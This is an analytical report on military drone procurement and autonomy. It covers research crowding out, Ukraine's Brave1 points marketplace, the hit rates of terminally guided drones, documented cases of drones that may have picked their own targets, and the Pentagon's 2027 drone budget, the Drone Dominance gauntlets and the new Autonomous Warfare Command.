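A neural network sorted the products into commercial and government software from their descriptions, and it agreed with human sorting only about 72% of the time. If it filed some police software under "commercial", part of the commercial gain is a government gain. The result held among the products that the network sorted with more confidence. A count of products is also weak evidence of whether anyone bought them.

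For military robots, the benefit would depend on how much of the data is useful to civil customers. Video of faces is useful to shops as well as police, but aerial video of tanks has little use outside an army. Recordings of how a drone handles wind or a failed motor might help a company that delivers parcels by drone.

### The case for crowding out

The main objection is that when the government suddenly spends more on research, some of the money just pays the same people more. Most research spending goes on salaries, and the supply of scientists and engineers grows slowly because training them takes years. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, found, using American wage data, that federal research spending raised scientists' pay significantly, especially in fields close to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Goolsbee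 concluded that the usual estimates of what research funding achieves may be 30% to 50% too high.

Firms that never deal with the government pay the higher wages too. Suppose a maker of warehouse robots has $10 million a year for engineers and pays each of them $200,000, so it employs 50. If military hiring raises engineers' wages by 5%, the same budget pays for fewer than 48.

The other studies barely detect this loss. Air Force winners and losers hire from the same pool, so a general rise in wages affects both and cancels out of the comparison. The same happens when a study compares two Chinese software firms. Moretti and colleagues compared whole industries, which captures more of the loss but still misses engineers whom an aircraft maker hires away from a robotics company in another industry. So it is quite possible that military money raises research at the firms that get it and lowers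 it elsewhere.

Nobody knows how large the hidden loss is. Applying Goolsbee's correction to the industry example above would cut the extra private research from $25–30 million to roughly $17–23 million, which is still crowding in. But the correction only adjusts for higher pay within the industry, and losses in other industries would add to the total. Wage effects should fade over a decade or so as students respond to higher pay, but companies that need engineers sooner would still face higher wages.

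Evidence from whole countries is weaker. *The Green Peace Dividend* (2024) tracks patents after military spending rises as a share of the economy. Patents on climate technology appear to fall, perhaps because military and green research have little in common. Total patenting seems to rise in one group of countries and may fall in a smaller group. The confidence intervals are too wide to put much weight on any of these results. Total military spending is still a useful measure for studying rearmament, because it includes weapons purchases and soldiers' pay as well as research. The rearmament of the past few years can't yet be tested this way, because patents take years to appear.

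### Bulk orders for robots

The biggest gap in the evidence is that none of these studies compared firms that received a bulk order with similar firms that did not. The Air Force study measured the effect of $50,000 research awards. It counted later military contracts as a success but did not examine their effect on civil work. The study of Chinese police contracts did cover purchases, but it compared purchases that came with a lot of data to purchases that came with little.

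Bulk orders may work differently. Howell and colleagues, drawing on earlier historical work, recount how large American military orders for transistors and integrated circuits in the 1950s and 1960s lowered prices and raised quality until civil manufacturers could use them. An order for 20,000 drones might do the same for motors and cameras. But it might also take up factory capacity that would have gone to making motors for other customers, and some drone parts, such as radios built to resist jamming, have few civil buyers.

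A few hundred small awards are unlikely to change robotics engineers' pay. But the 2025 reconciliation law set aside $16.0 billion for low-cost weapons, enough to fund 320,000 open awards, and spending on that scale could change wages and the price of parts. Evidence from small awards can't rule this out. Evidence from facial recognition helps only a little, because each additional robot costs nearly as much as the first, while software can be copied for almost nothing.

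The Pentagon could fill part of the gap cheaply by scoring applicants for its new "strategic breakthrough" awards and keeping the scores, including the losers'. These awards require a spending-plan commitment, which makes them much closer to an order than an open award is. If enough firms apply, economists could repeat the cut-off comparison in a few years.

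## Ukraine: wartime buying and drones that steer themselves to the target

Ukraine has ordered robots in bulk, probably on a larger scale than any other country. Studies of research funding leave out such orders. Ukrainian factories made about 2 million drones in 2024. In July 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky said the country was making 10 million a year and aimed to reach 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*, 2026).

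Ukraine has far fewer soldiers than Russia and wants to replace soldiers at the front with machines. Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, interviewed dozens of officers, officials and drone makers for CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025. She wrote that in December 2024 Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry. People steered all the machines by remote control.

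Most of the drones are "first-person-view" (FPV) models, small aircraft whose pilot sees through the drone's camera and flies it into the target. They are cheap enough to use once. Chiu (2026) reports in *Ukraine Kills Russia’s $19M Mi-28 Helicopter With $400 FPV Drone* that a $400 drone destroyed a Russian helicopter worth $19 million. Comparing those two prices overstates the drone's cost advantage because it ignores the drones that missed.

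### How units choose their drones

The Ukrainian government set up Brave1 in 2023 to bring inventors, soldiers and officials together. It gives companies grants and helps them test their products with the army. Brave1 counted more than 1,500 companies in its network after two years. In April 2025 it opened an online shop, Brave1 Market, with more than 1,000 products, according to Janes' *Ukraine's Brave1 launches ‘Amazon-style' marketplace for purchasing defence equipment*.

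Since August 2025, units have been able to buy from the Brave1 Market with "ePoints", which they earn by hitting the enemy. A drone crew sends in video of a strike, and the unit receives points once officials confirm the hit in Delta, the army's shared digital map. The unit picks a product, the state pays the manufacturer, and the drones go straight to the unit. The first such order reached the 3rd Separate Assault Brigade in six days, according to Digital State UA's *Ukraine's Brave1 Market*.

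The ministry can influence what units attack by changing how many points each target is worth. In the summer of 2025 a tank was worth 8 points and an enemy drone pilot 25, a commander told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Later values ranged from about six points for killing a soldier to 50 for a mobile rocket launcher, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine turned combat into currency*. Units with the most points get the best equipment first, so the scheme may widen the gap between strong and weak units.

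This system removes much of the "valley of death" for manufacturers, because a firm can sell soldiers a drone they like within days instead of waiting for a new budget. But the shop handles only a small part of Ukraine's drones. Units ordered more than 500,000 drones with points in less than a year, according to *Over 500,000 drones ordered by the military through Brave1 Market*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. That is about an eighth of the four million a year that Forces News reported in early 2026, and a twentieth of Zelensky's later figure. The rest reach the army mainly through central contracts, foreign donors and volunteers.

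In the first six months, units ordered 240,000 drones but received just over 160,000, according to ArmyInform's *Troops Have Ordered 240,000 Drones Using Combat Points Through Brave1 Market* (2026).

### What the money buys

By the middle of 2026 the points scheme had paid for equipment worth 33 billion hryvnias, or about $750 million. That is about $1,500 for each of the 500,000 drones, but the true average is lower because units also bought ground robots and jamming equipment.

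Central buying is also growing fast. By October 2026 the defence ministry's procurement agency had ordered 5.5 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025 and received almost 3.7 times as many, according to Powers (2026), *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*. The headline is misleading because the ministry counted deliveries to one agency, not national production, and because 3.7 times as many is a rise of 270%, not 370%.

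These figures don't include an official total for drone spending, but at $400 each, 10 million drones would cost $4 billion a year, and many models cost more. Ukraine also makes about 300 long-range attack drones a day and plans to make 1,000, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026). European governments pay part of the bill. The European Union paid €1.2 billion for drones and missiles on 7 October, and Powers reported that Ukraine had still not used €15.4 billion of the EU defence support available to it for 2026. Limited factory capacity or slow paperwork may therefore have delayed deliveries more than a lack of money at that point.

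Ukraine has also placed large orders with foreign companies. After a demonstration in 2024, it ordered more than 200 reconnaissance drones from Shield AI, which could then build only 120 a year. The German company Helsing has delivered AI-guided attack drones.

### Why makers turned to terminal guidance

A remotely piloted drone depends on its radio link, which both armies try to jam by broadcasting noise on the same frequencies. Some Russian jammers protect a single vehicle or gun by blocking signals within a radius of about 200 to 300 metres. An attacking drone therefore often loses contact with its pilot just before it arrives. At 100 km/h, it would fly the last 300 metres with nobody steering for about 11 seconds.

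Hills and buildings also block the signal, and the jammers that protect Ukrainian troops sometimes cut off Ukrainian drones. Pilots told Bondar that even a working link can lag by two to three seconds, during which a truck moving at 40 km/h travels 22 to 33 metres.

With terminal guidance, the drone no longer needs the link at the end of the flight. In a demonstration for Bondar by The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, the work was divided like this:

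1. The pilot flew the drone by radio and looked for a target on the video feed.
2. When a truck appeared, the pilot chose it and flipped a switch.
3. The software drew a box around the truck and followed it from one video frame to the next.
4. A second program flew the drone towards the box.

On another widely used system, the pilot can still make small corrections if the radio works. If it doesn't, the drone continues without the pilot. The pilot decides what to attack but may be unable to call off the attack.

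Better software lengthens the stretch that a drone flies on its own. Bondar reported that the distance at which drones can recognise a target in combat had grown from 300 metres to about a kilometre. At 100 km/h, a drone that locks on at a kilometre flies for 36 seconds before impact. A bus could pull up beside the target truck in that time, and a pilot who had lost the link could not react.

Some drones instead avoid jamming by sending their signals through a thin optical fibre that unrolls behind them, which keeps the pilot in control until impact. The fibre limits the drone's range and can snag. Jamming can still disrupt drones with terminal guidance, since a pilot usually needs the radio to find the target first.

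### How much guidance raises the hit rate

Bondar reported that guidance raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to 70–80%. She did not test this herself but took the figures from interviews. She wrote that several people from different military organisations and companies agreed on them, but some of those people sell guidance systems. An attack counts as successful if it hits any part of a tank or trench, so the tank may still be repairable.

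She said guidance makes a strike three to four times as likely to succeed, a figure that Breaking Defense (2025) and others repeated. That is the low end of what her own numbers imply, since a rise from 20% to 70% is a factor of 3.5 and a rise from 10% to 80% is a factor of eight.

The gain also depends on the pilot. Bondar's interviewees said that highly skilled pilots hit 30–50% of the time without guidance. Kirichenko (2025), writing for the US Army War College, started from the same 30–50% and put the guided rate at around 80%, or 1.6 to 2.7 times higher. Guidance therefore helps novices far more than experts. This matters to an army short of pilots, because soldiers can learn to use the guided mode in less than a day.

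The savings can be calculated from the hit rate. If a share p of drones hit, an army needs 1/p drones per hit on average. If each attempt is independent, the chance that n drones all miss is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the army can also calculate how many it needs to be 95% sure of at least one hit. The table assumes a $400 drone and a guidance module that adds $100, the top of the price range that The Fourth Law gave.

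| | Hit rate | Drones per hit, on average | Drones for a 95% chance of a hit | Cost of drones per hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pilot, low estimate | 10% | 10 | 29 | $4,000 |
| Ordinary pilot, high estimate | 20% | 5 | 14 | $2,000 |
| Skilled pilot | 40% | 2.5 | 6 | $1,000 |
| Guided, low estimate | 70% | 1.4 | 3 | $710 |
| Guided, high estimate | 80% | 1.25 | 2 | $625 |

This fits what Bondar heard from the front, where one or two guided drones did the work of eight or nine ordinary ones. But the attempts aren't really independent. If a jammer stops the first remotely piloted drone, it will probably stop the next ten, and an army could lose all 29 without a hit.

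The purchase makes sense even if the claimed hit rates are far too high. The module adds a quarter to the drone's price, so it pays for itself if it raises the hit rate by more than a quarter, which for a skilled pilot means from 40% to above 50%.

The Ukrainian ministry could probably produce a much better estimate. It already checks video of the hits that earn points. Misses earn nothing, so the videos alone can't give a hit rate, but the ministry also knows how many drones of each type a unit received. It could compare a unit's confirmed hits per drone used before and after the unit got guided drones, which would at least remove the differences between good and bad crews.

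Ukraine began buying its first 10,000 guided drones in 2024, equal to about 0.5% of that year's drone production. Reports from 2026 describe much wider use but give no comparable new hit rate. Trench Art's *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026) described July attacks on Russian supply lines with the Hornet, a drone from former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt's company, Swift Beat.

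### Have drones chosen their own targets?

In March 2025 Bondar found no fully autonomous weapons in use in Ukraine. Software recognised objects and flew the final approach, but people decided what to attack. A programmer with Ukraine's National Guard called this "task-level autonomy" in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*.

The first evidence that machines were choosing targets came from Russian drones. Ukrainian forces captured examples of the V2U, an attack drone that can fly without a radio link or satellite navigation. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) lists independent target selection among the behaviour that observers had seen on the battlefield.

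The best-documented attack took place on 6 July 2026 in the city of Zaporizhzhia. A small Russian drone of a type called Molniya flew towards a petrol station, hit a wall nearby and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. Kramer (2026) investigated the case for The New York Times. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of that investigation, Ukrainian specialists gave several reasons for thinking that no pilot was involved:

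- The drones had cameras but no antennas, and none of the group of about six was sending radio signals.
- Each wreck that investigators examined held a small computer able to run image-recognition software.
- The computer's memory was not encrypted. It held pictures of the terrain, for navigation, and code that listed the kinds of object the drone should attack.

The specialists concluded that a person had sent the drone to the petrol station and that its software was meant to choose the exact target there, probably propane tanks. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that Bondar called the attack the first documented case in which a Russian drone with an autonomous system killed civilians.

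The evidence is good, but all of it comes from Ukrainian officials and experts. Although reporters saw the remains of two similar drones, the article did not show the wreck of the one that killed the three people. It is also debatable how much the machine decided. Under the draft definition from the Geneva talks, the drone would count as autonomous, because a weapon can qualify even when a person has set the type of target. Someone applying the Pentagon's scheme might argue that the operator had picked a "specific target group", the tanks at one petrol station. The deaths came from the decision to attack a petrol station in a city and from the software's failure to fly around a building, and a drone with ordinary terminal guidance could have hit the same wall.

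The case is still much stronger than the one people usually cite as the first, from Libya in 2020. In March 2021, the UN Panel of Experts on Libya reported attacks on retreating forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. It named the Kargu-2, a Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive, as an example of the lethal autonomous weapons involved, and wrote that these weapons could attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition".

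Many news outlets took this to mean that a robot had hunted down and killed people on its own. The panel's job was to investigate breaches of the UN arms embargo, and it established that someone had brought Kargu-2s into Libya in violation of it. It gave no date, place or victim for any attack in which a Kargu-2 picked its own target, and it did not explain how it knew which mode the operators had used. The drone's maker, STM, said that a person had to press a button before it would attack. The report shows that a drone advertised as able to choose its own targets was in a war zone, but it does not establish whether anyone switched that capability on.

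Ukraine is also testing drones that choose targets. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, said in July 2026 that Ukrainian forces were testing them in Russian-occupied Crimea. As of late August, nobody had reported deaths from those tests. According to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026), the Khartia brigade has described using Swift Beat's Bumblebee drone, which can work with or without a pilot. But a drone that can finish an attack without a pilot may only have terminal guidance, so the brigade's description doesn't show whether a person or the drone picks the target.

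Companies plan to go further. The head of The Fourth Law told the BBC that a soldier would one day press a button in a phone app and the drone would do the rest, including finding the target (*The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*). Another firm, ZIR, told Bondar in 2025 that its system could be sent to find and attack targets inside a set zone without any communication. Its software recognises civilian cars and minivans as well as tanks, so the danger to civilians would depend heavily on which categories the user allowed it to attack. These claims describe what the products are meant to do, and they don't show whether any unit has used them that way.

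By late 2026, terminal guidance was in routine use, and drones that choose their own targets had moved from company plans to a few documented or officially admitted trials. Zelensky has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027 (Kakissis, 2026, *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*).

### Civil parts and free software

The Russian drones carried an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a computer module that costs a few hundred dollars and was designed for civil robots. Nvidia confirmed the module's identity from photographs and said it does not sell the module in Russia and cannot trace every unit that passes through resellers. Ukrainian intelligence found another in a Russian cruise missile. Markings showed that this module was made in March 2025, long after Western governments had restricted such exports. The German firm Quantum Systems uses the same type of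 module in drones it supplies to Ukraine.

Stanley, the car that won DARPA's desert race in 2005, needed six computers in its boot. The Fourth Law sells a camera and a small computer with guidance software for $50 to $100. Demand for such parts, mostly from civil buyers, made them cheap, so the drones are largely a case of spin-on, the military use of civil technology. China makes many of the other components and restricts their sale to Ukraine.

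Much of the software was free. ZIR builds on ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot that hobbyists and researchers also use. Ukrainian engineers take public image-recognition models and retrain them on pictures from the war. They tend to make small models for one job, such as finding vehicles in footage from one type of drone, because small models run on cheap chips and are quick to update.

The Ukrainian start-up Respeecher made artificial voices for Hollywood productions before the war. Its algorithms now help Zvook, an air-defence network of microphones that detects drones and missiles. Each station costs about $500, and Bondar reported that 1.6% of the alerts were false.

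### What battlefield data is worth

Ukraine has millions of hours of drone footage, and a defence ministry team called Avengers has spent years labelling part of it to train software. Few armies have such recent pictures of enemy tanks under nets, in snow or half hidden by trees, filmed by a shaking drone. The team tests models on a separate set of images, including camouflaged versions of the same vehicles, to check whether a model has learned what a tank looks like or has only memorised the training pictures.

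Approved companies can train their software on selected footage inside the ministry's own system, without taking the data away. This lets Ukraine give many firms access while keeping control of the data. Ukraine has begun to use this access in its dealings with allies. Powers reported a deal under which British companies will use Ukrainian battlefield data to develop swarms of AI drones.

The data loses value quickly. Early in the war, Avengers trained its models on video from roadside cameras, which showed Russian columns driving along main roads. When the Russians left northern Ukraine, the columns disappeared and those models became much less useful. When a new type of drone appears, Zvook needs about a week of recordings before it can recognise its sound. A copy of Ukraine's footage bought today would probably be out of date within a year or two, so continuing access is worth more than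 a single copy.

The points scheme may add to the supply, since every confirmed hit comes with a video that somebody has checked.

The footage has few civil customers. Ukrainian methods for flying without satellite signals and for spotting small objects in poor-quality images have clearer civil value.

### Clearing mines

Software that recognises objects in pictures is also useful for finding mines. Ukrainian officials estimated in 2025 that mines and unexploded shells might lie in more than 130,000 square kilometres of the country, an area about the size of Greece. Much of it is farmland, and much is probably safe, but farmers can't tell which fields are. Searching by hand is slow, so the HALO Trust, a mine-clearance charity, flies drones over suspect land and uses software to look for mines and craters in the pictures.

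An attack drone that misses one target in four is still worth buying, but nobody can safely plough a field where software has missed one mine in four. Clearance teams therefore use the pictures mainly to decide where to search first, and people or armoured machines still check the ground. Ground robots can also do some of the dangerous work, as they did for the army at Lyptsi.

Other civil uses have been slow to appear. Ukraine closed its airspace to civil flights in February 2022, which leaves drone makers few customers at home besides the army. Engineers who might have built delivery or farm drones have good patriotic and financial reasons to build weapons. Mine clearance is an exception because the war increased the need for it and governments and charities will pay for it.

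## The Pentagon's 54.6 billion dollar request for unmanned systems

The United States buys far fewer attack drones than Ukraine. In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for enough money to change that, requesting $54.6 billion for a small office that had received $225.9 million the year before. By early December Congress had approved none of the increase. Drone companies still had to take the request seriously because it is one of the few public signs of what the Pentagon intends to buy.

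### Replicator and its successor

The Pentagon had already tried to buy drones in bulk. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, announced Replicator, an effort to field thousands of "attritable" autonomous systems (cheap enough to lose in combat) within 18 to 24 months. The Pentagon kept most of the numbers secret, but press accounts put the total fielded by August 2025, when the 24 months ended, in the hundreds.

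Later in 2025 the Pentagon replaced Replicator with the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG). Officials have said little about what it does, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026). Jules Hurst, then the Pentagon's acting budget chief, called it a "pathfinder" that tests companies' systems and the software that coordinates them, and tells the companies what to fix. The Army, Navy and other services would then run many of the programmes. Much of the $54.6 billion would therefore probably have passed through the group to the services and their suppliers.

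### Where 54, 54.6 and 75 billion come from

News reports put the request at $54 billion, $54.6 billion or $75 billion, and all three figures are defensible. The table of selected initiatives in the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) shows $53.6 billion of mandatory money and $1.0 billion of discretionary money for the group, a total of $54.6 billion. The mandatory part alone rounds to $54 billion.

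Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) gives the largest figure. Hurst told reporters that the Pentagon wanted another $21 billion for munitions, counter-drone technology and advanced systems such as the collaborative combat aircraft, a large drone meant to fly alongside piloted fighters. That brings the $53.6 billion to $74.6 billion.

The $75 billion total is the best figure for measuring growth. For fiscal 2026 the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems and $3.1 billion for counter-drone weapons, or $16.5 billion in all. The 2027 total is about four and a half times that, if the categories roughly match. DAWG's budget would grow 242-fold, but that mostly reflects a shift of money between offices, since other parts of the Pentagon were already buying drones.

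### How much of the money is for autonomy

Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, divides the $53.6 billion into five parts:

| Purpose | Billions of dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Buying unmanned systems | 16.9 | 31.5% |
| Counter-drone systems | 14.4 | 26.9% |
| Contested logistics (supplying troops while an enemy attacks the supply lines) | 13.5 | 25.2% |
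| Collaborative autonomy | 4.5 | 8.4% |
| Institutions and personnel | 4.3 | 8.0% |

Only $4.5 billion, or 8% of the request, is plainly for autonomy. It would go to "collaborative autonomy", presumably software that lets several machines work together. Counting every unmanned system as autonomous raises the share to 40%, but some of the drones may be remotely controlled. The true share is probably somewhere in between, and would depend on which drones the services chose. More than half of the money was for shooting down drones and moving supplies, although some of the machines used for this may steer themselves too.

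It is also unclear how much of this would have gone into large orders. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who briefed reporters alongside Hurst, said it made sense to give the group research money because drone designs now change within weeks. The Pentagon can buy finished drones with research money, but Whitney said it typically does not buy a large lot of one model that way. The $16.9 billion therefore did not guarantee any manufacturer a large order for a single model.

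In October, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked for roughly $50 billion in reconciliation money to build millions of autonomous systems. Oliverio treated this as possibly separate from the $53.6 billion. But the Congressional Research Service table lists the $53.6 billion as mandatory money, which the Pentagon expected Congress to provide through reconciliation, so Hegseth was almost certainly asking again for the same money.

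### What a doubtful request is worth

An investor who in April gave the $53.6 billion a one-in-four chance of getting through Congress would still have expected $13.4 billion on average, as much as the Pentagon had requested for all its autonomous systems the year before. The comparison is loose, since the new money also covered logistics and counter-drone weapons. Still, a request can raise a drone company's value on the day the Pentagon publishes it, even if most people expect Congress to refuse, because investors count the chance that it passes. Venture funds, which were already backing weapons companies such as Anduril, could invest on that basis immediately.

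A company that expands on the strength of a request is also exposed when the odds fall, as they did over the following months.

### What Congress did with it

Congress normally passes two defence bills a year. The authorisation act sets policy and the amount the Pentagon may spend on each programme, and the appropriations act provides the money. The mandatory $53.6 billion needed a separate reconciliation bill, which the armed services committees would write.

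The yearly bills therefore dealt only with the group's $1.0 billion discretionary request. The Senate Armed Services Committee and the House Appropriations Committee each approved that amount in June, and the full House did the same when it passed its authorisation bill on 22 July. The Senate committee also added a condition that would have held back some of the group's funds, and some of Hegseth's travel money, until the Pentagon delivered reports required by earlier laws.

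Support for the reconciliation bill was weakening. In April Ken Calvert, the Republican who chairs the House panel on defence spending, had told Air Force officials to put their priorities in the regular budget or an emergency request. In June Senate appropriators called reliance on a party-line bill "a terrible risk" (Novelly, 2026, *‘A terrible risk’*). Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said in November that the $350 billion bill the White House wanted was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). Any smaller bill would leave little for drones, since Rogers said it would have to cover the shortfall that operations in Venezuela and Iran had left in the defence budget.

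Senate appropriators offered a partial replacement that same month. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* reports that their draft moved nearly $69 billion of the administration's mandatory requests into ordinary yearly funding. The draft includes $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, with an additional $3 billion for DAWG and $2 billion for Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon's counter-drone office. If the $3 billion comes on top of the $1.0 billion already requested, as the word "additional" suggests, DAWG would get about $4 billion, which is 18 times its 2026 budget and 7% of what the Pentagon asked for.

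The appropriators were more generous to other programmes. They provided $9.4 billion for Golden Dome, the planned missile shield, which is more than half of its $17.5 billion mandatory request, compared with less than 6% for DAWG. They also put $40.6 billion into new multiyear contracts for nine kinds of missile, most of them from established contractors.

The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) dated its draft 15 November and labelled it for markup, the meeting at which members amend a bill and vote on it. The House committee's version has only the $1.0 billion, so the two chambers would have to settle the difference before the bill could become law. Meanwhile, the Pentagon was still on stopgap funding, which usually holds a programme to the previous year's rate of spending. At that rate, the office that had asked for $54.6 billion would have had about $44 million for the first ten weeks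 of the fiscal year.

The authorisation bill was further along. On 8 December negotiators released a compromise between the Senate Armed Services Committee's June bill and the one the House passed in July (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026). It authorises $1.141 trillion (The Defense Post, *Final $1.14 Trillion US Defense Bill Leaves Out Iran War Limits*, 2026). It meets the administration's request for ordinary funding but leaves out the $350 billion in mandatory money (Carter, *What's in the $1.15 trillion National Defense Authorization Act?*, 2026). Both earlier versions gave DAWG $1.0 billion, so that is the most likely figure in the compromise. The House and Senate had each released a text, and Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that they still disagreed on some points. Both chambers still had to pass the bill and the president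 had to sign it.

The compromise also contains drone policy that costs little. The section headings in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) cover test corridors for small drones, a framework for making different drones work together, and autonomy requirements for unmanned ships. Common standards could matter a good deal to small suppliers, because they would let a company sell the same radio or camera to several drone makers.

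### Drone Dominance

The administration uses the name Drone Dominance both for the whole $53.6 billion and for a much smaller programme that is already buying attack drones. The smaller programme does not depend on the 2027 budget. Hegseth said its money came from the July 2025 reconciliation law, according to The Defense Post.

The Pentagon buys drones in rounds it calls gauntlets. Military operators fly the competing drones, officials rank them on a public leaderboard, and firms with higher scores get larger orders. TWZ's *Pentagon Launches $1B Program* reported that the prices are fixed, so a firm has to absorb any rise in its costs.

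The first plan appears in the U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply*. Officials had changed several of its targets by the middle of 2026:

| | First plan, December 2025 | Later position, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | $1 billion over two years | About $1.1 billion over 18 months |
| Total drones | More than 300,000 | More than 200,000 |
| First round | 30,000 from 12 firms at $5,000 each | About 30,000 from 11 firms |
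| Drones in the largest round | 150,000 | 150,000 |
| Lowest target price | $2,300 | About $3,000 |

The Pentagon, which the administration now also calls the Department of War, gave the new price target in June. The first budget divided by the original target of 300,000 drones comes to about $3,300 each, while the later figures come to $5,500. Some of the money may pay for tests or for other kinds of drone, but the programme now seems likely to get fewer drones for its money. At the rate Zelensky claimed in July, Ukraine would make even the original 300,000 in less than two weeks.

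The first round took place at Fort Benning, Georgia, in February and March 2026. The winners had to deliver half of their drones within two and a half months and the rest within four and a half. By 25 August, more than five months after the contest, they had delivered 13,440 of the 22,320 drones on the programme's order tracker, or 60% (Roblin, 2026, *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*). Only three of the eleven firms had finished. The official figure of 30,000 orders is about 7,700 higher than the tracker's, and bonus orders may explain part of the gap. Neros, a California company founded by drone racers in 2023, delivered all of its 2,400 drones in July and received a bonus order for 2,000 more.

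Roblin blames a shortage of parts. American law bars the Pentagon from buying drones with Chinese components, and factories elsewhere do not make enough motors, batteries, sensors and speed controllers to replace them. The Pentagon expected this, and officials told lawmakers that the first order was partly meant to expose supply chain limits, according to DroneLife.

The Pentagon planned to buy about 60,000 drones for the second round, at Fort Carson in Colorado. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* that operators flew 23 models from 19 companies, and that all 11 models they tested at long range reached 15 km. In the first round, only 24% of drones had reached 10 km. Some of the improvement may come from a different set of entrants, but it took only half a year.

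Neros won the close-combat category and an order for 14,000 drones, while Perennial Autonomy, another of Eric Schmidt's companies, won the long-range category and an order for 8,000 (Terrill, 2026, *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition*). Together, the two firms won more than a third of the planned purchase. The winning Neros drone has terminal guidance, so it would probably count as semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's rules.

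The published figures don't clearly support officials' statement that the second-round drones were cheaper than the first-round ones. Terrill put Neros's orders from the competitions at roughly $100 million, or about $5,400 for each of its 18,400 drones from both rounds. That is above the $5,000 planned for the first round, but the total may include controllers, spare parts or training, and the drones may differ between rounds.

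A contest for drones that drop bombs was due to begin in October. The third round should start in spring 2027 and the last in the autumn. West (2026) told the Senate that the Pentagon would have bought more than 200,000 drones by January 2028.

### A command for unmanned weapons

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star officer. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that it would have "service-like authorities", which presumably means that it could buy equipment and train people somewhat as the Army or Navy does. Each service will set up a component command under it, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

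A temporary team called Project Agincourt is setting up the command. Its chief executive is Owen West, who took leave from running the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that manages Drone Dominance. A memo of 30 November gave the team until 31 December to discuss the new buying powers with Congress, and until 7 January to send the president a nominee for commander. The command should begin operating by 1 October 2027. These dates come from *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

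Congress would have to pass a law to create a full command of this kind. If it does not, Hegseth can delegate the Pentagon's existing powers, according to the memo. That would let the work start on time, but a later defence secretary could withdraw those powers just as easily.

The command may matter to suppliers for longer than any single budget. DAWG replaced Replicator after about two years, and a company that had planned around Replicator had to find a new customer. A command with its own officers, career paths and legal basis is harder to close, and its commander would have a reason to ask Congress for drones every year.

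### One-time money or steady money

Hurst said that the Pentagon had used mandatory funding for "a one-time plus up" and to gain flexibility over when to commit the money. Hegseth also called the $50 billion a one-time investment. The argument is that American factories can't yet make cheap drones in large numbers, so the government pays once to get production going, after which the drones are cheap enough for the regular budget. MeriTalk reported that officials had expected this move to regular budgets from the start of Drone Dominance.

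The Senate Appropriations Committee responded in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. It wrote that progress depends on steady and predictable increases, and that "none will be achieved by one-time infusions of cash alone". It argued that one-time funding weakens the signals that draw private investment, and noted that the Pentagon had committed only half of the 2025 reconciliation money almost a year after Congress passed it. Appropriators have their own interest in this dispute, because the armed services committees write the defence part of a reconciliation bill.

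The Pentagon has until September 2029 to commit the 2025 money, so committing half in the first year is ahead of an even pace and weak evidence of slow spending. Ordinary appropriations have also been unsteady lately, and the military spent all of fiscal 2025 under stopgap funding. Drone Dominance already had its money, so it could plan orders for 60,000 drones in September whatever happened to the 2027 budget.

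One-time money can pay for a drone assembly plant if the order is large enough or the price per drone is high enough. Take the earlier example of a factory that costs $10 million and earns $1,500 on each drone. A single order for 5,000 drones brings in $7.5 million, so the company would lose money by building. Now suppose the order might be renewed in each of the next two years, with a chance r each time. The expected income is then 7.5 × (1 + r + r²) million dollars, which exceeds $10 million once r is above about 26%. The company could also charge $500 more for each drone and recover the whole cost from the first order.

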